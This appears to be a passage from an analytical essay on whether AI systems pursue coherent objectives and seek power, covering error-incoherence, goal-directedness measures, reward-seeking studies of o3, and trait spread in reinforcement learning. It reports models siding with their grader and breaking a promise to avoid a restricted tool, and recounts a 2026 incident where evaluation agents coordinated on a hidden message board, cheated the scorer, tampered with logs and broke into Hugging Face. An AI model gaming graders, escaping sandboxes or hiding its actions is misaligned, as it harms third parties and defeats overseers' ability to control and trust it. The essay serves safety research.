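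Suppose a grid system should give a town 10 units of electricity. In three runs it supplies 6, 7 and 8. The average is 7, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is about 0.67. Error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, is about 7 percent. Another system supplies 6, 10 and 14. Its total error is only slightly larger, but its average is exactly right, so its error-incoherence is 100 percent. The first system behaves as though its objective were to give the town too little, while the second system's failures look more like industrial accidents.

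*The Hot Mess of AI* takes its title from a 2023 theory by Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In a synthetic environment, it found that variance came to dominate the error as models grew. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding of *Utility Engineering*, because a model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail erratically at a task that is too hard for it. Error-incoherence is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as models become more consistent. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1 in a larger model, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 percent.

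The measure is also hard to apply to the power-seeking argument because it compares separate runs, while Carlsmith's condition of coherent execution concerns behavior within a single run. A system could start each run with a different bad objective and pursue it competently to the end. Its behavior would vary widely across runs, yet in any one of them it could carry out a plan to take power. High variance is therefore evidence against a lasting objective, but not against an objective within one task. Low variance doesn't establish either kind of objective, because a system with a fixed bad habit also makes the same mistake every time.

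### Measures of goal-directedness

A more direct approach is to measure how far a system's behavior is aimed at a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines such a measure for a known utility function. For each possible level of expected utility, the method uses the function to predict how an agent would behave, assuming only that the agent achieves that level. The agent's score depends on how much better the best of these predictions matches its actual behavior than random guessing does.

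Suppose the courier chooses between two roads each day, and the utility function gives 1 for the quicker road and 0 for the slower one. An agent with an expected utility of *p* takes the quicker road with probability *p*. If the courier takes it on a fraction *q* of days, the best prediction sets *p* equal to *q*, and her score in bits is

1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

She scores 1 if she always takes the quicker road, about 0.53 if she takes it nine days in ten, and 0 if she takes it half the time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes this as measuring how likely it is that an agent's performance on the utility function is an accident. (A courier who always took the slower road would also score 1, since the function predicts her behavior just as well once we know she does as badly as possible.)

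This measure presupposes a utility function, but only as a standard that an observer applies to the agent. The courier may have no numbers in her head and may often miss the better road. The assumption is harmless for a goal that an agent either meets or misses. It matters more when outcomes come in degrees, because the observer then has to decide how much an evening delivery is worth before measuring anything. An observer who could use any utility function could pick Shah's, and every predictable system would get the top score.

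A system with a low score can still gain power. The random satisficer with four plans and a threshold of 0.75 picks each plan a quarter of the time. If we measure it against its chance of success, random guessing predicts its behavior perfectly, so it scores 0 even though it gains power half the time.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this definition and with attempts to find goals in a system's internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a system *really* has a goal, but less serious for Carlsmith, because he only needs the assumption that a system plans toward objectives to help predict its behavior. Two observers may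 describe a system's goal differently, but if their descriptions lead to different predictions about a new situation, at most one of those predictions will be right.

### Models that follow their grader

One way to test such a prediction is to change what a system believes and see whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this for one possible objective, getting high scores from the grader, the automated process that evaluates a model's outputs. In ordinary training, a model with this objective usually behaves the same way as a model whose objective is to do what its developers intend. Their behavior differs only when the outputs that score highest are not the ones the developers intend.

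The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain style of code, *f*, while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how AI models respond, so the models had no behavior to imitate. The measure is

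rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and users don't − rate of *f* when users want *f* and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the test, which described only one party's wishes, failed because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. To check the new version, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). In a set of short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

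They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an imaginary European law, the gaps changed comparatively little. So training didn't simply make the model more obedient to anyone whose wishes it had read about.

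In another test, directly relevant to power, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The restricted tool gives very little power, but the late version's choice to take it depended heavily on whether taking it would serve the grader's wishes. Neither a fixed habit of using every available tool nor a fixed habit of keeping promises can explain this. The planning premise predicts this pattern, and finding it didn't require assuming a utility function.

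This does not show how long the objective lasts. A model may want approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, which would give it no reason to save up power for later episodes. A model that seeks approval to gain influence would have such a reason, but the two would look alike while a grader is watching.

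They also treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a particular range of situations. A model might follow its grader in coding tasks but not in conversation, so these results are not evidence of one objective that governs everything it does. The same kind of training also doesn't always produce the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning are published, and the effect did not replicate. The effect varied even among models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, reports that one such model's average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, while another's moved far less.

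### Why such dispositions spread in training

If reward-seeking appears in some training runs and not others, we need to know what makes it more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which pressures increase a trait during reinforcement learning, and test it on several training setups. Højmark and colleagues suggest that one such pressure is the high score that following the grader earns in many environments, so they expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on this strategy more.

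*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If *z* is how strongly an attempt shows a trait and *w* is how much training reinforces that attempt, the average level of the trait changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*)/E[*w*] + E[*w*Δ*z*]/E[*w*].

The first term, selection, is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to get more reinforcement. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait as it is passed on.

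Suppose a model looks for the grading script in 10 percent of its attempts. These attempts receive an average reward of 0.8, and the others receive 0.4. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to reward and otherwise passes the behavior on unchanged, the share of attempts in which the model looks for the script rises to (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 18 percent, after one round and to about 31 percent after two.

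This calculation doesn't depend on why the model looks for the script. A habit of opening a file with a certain name spreads just as fast as an objective of scoring well, as long as the two lead to the same reward. But suppose that only one environment in ten has a file with that name. The habit increases reward only there, so attempts that follow it average 0.44, and its share rises from 10 percent to just under 11. A model that works out what each environment rewards can gain in all of them, so the share of that disposition still rises to 18 percent. Variety in the environments could therefore favor objectives over habits.

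*Trait Hitchhiking* tested its equation on a model that was learning to solve grade-school math problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, which the study held fixed so that only selection could change how often they appeared. It tracked one feature that was initially correlated with reward, one that was negatively correlated and one that was neutral. The initial correlation indicated whether a feature would become more or less common, but not by how much or by what path, and the features leveled off early while the model's accuracy kept improving. The experiment supports the paper's account of how traits spread, but these features are far from being objectives, and it did not show that any goal spread.

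*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason for similar caution. In its model, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern causes behavior that gets it selected, and the outcome also depends on which patterns were likely to begin with. A "motivation" can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after every opening one, so selection for motivations need not produce a coherent long-term goal.

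Still, this account weakens Grace's point about commercial pressure. Customers may well want tame systems with predictable habits, but they also want a single assistant that can handle many kinds of work. Training for that variety may produce a system that pursues high scores, though no customer asked for one. But the objective this training favors is scoring well on the current task, and variety alone is no reason to expect an objective that carries over from one task to the next.

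### Agents that broke out of an evaluation

In July 2026, an objective within one task led AI agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), but they found a way to communicate. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident together at OpenAI.

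*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a universal cheat for the evaluation. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

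Habit is a poor explanation for the agents' later steps, though it might explain the first ones, since an agent that has often benefited from reading grading scripts may look for one wherever it is. The agents had a way to cheat, and when they met a new obstacle, they devised new ways around it, including an attack on another company. The access they gained made sense as a means to a good score. They behaved as the planning premise predicts, and their objective may have been only to do well on the evaluation.

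We need not suppose that the agents wanted power for anything beyond their scores. If they had, we would expect them to have been interested in access unrelated to the scorer. One could test this by giving similar agents the scorer's code at the start. Agents that cared only about their scores would lose this reason to break in, while agents with a lasting interest in access would still have one. METR also inferred the motive partly from the agents' records of what they were doing, and noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

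The agents' dispositions also varied. Around 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, and at least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly describes the misbehavior of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly aimed at doing well in training and evaluations.

The message board also complicates Carlsmith's condition on how far ahead an AI's objectives must reach. Agents that share what they find can use access that others gained, so a project can continue for days even if each agent cares only about its own task. The agents must have similar objectives at the same time, which is likely if they are working on the same evaluation.

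In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR rates such incidents on two scales. The first is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's intended limits, for example by acquiring resources it wasn't meant to have. The second is how much it did to avoid detection. An agent whose only objective was a good score on one task could rate high on both. To find out whether it had any other objective, investigators would have to see what it did with its access when no score was at stake.
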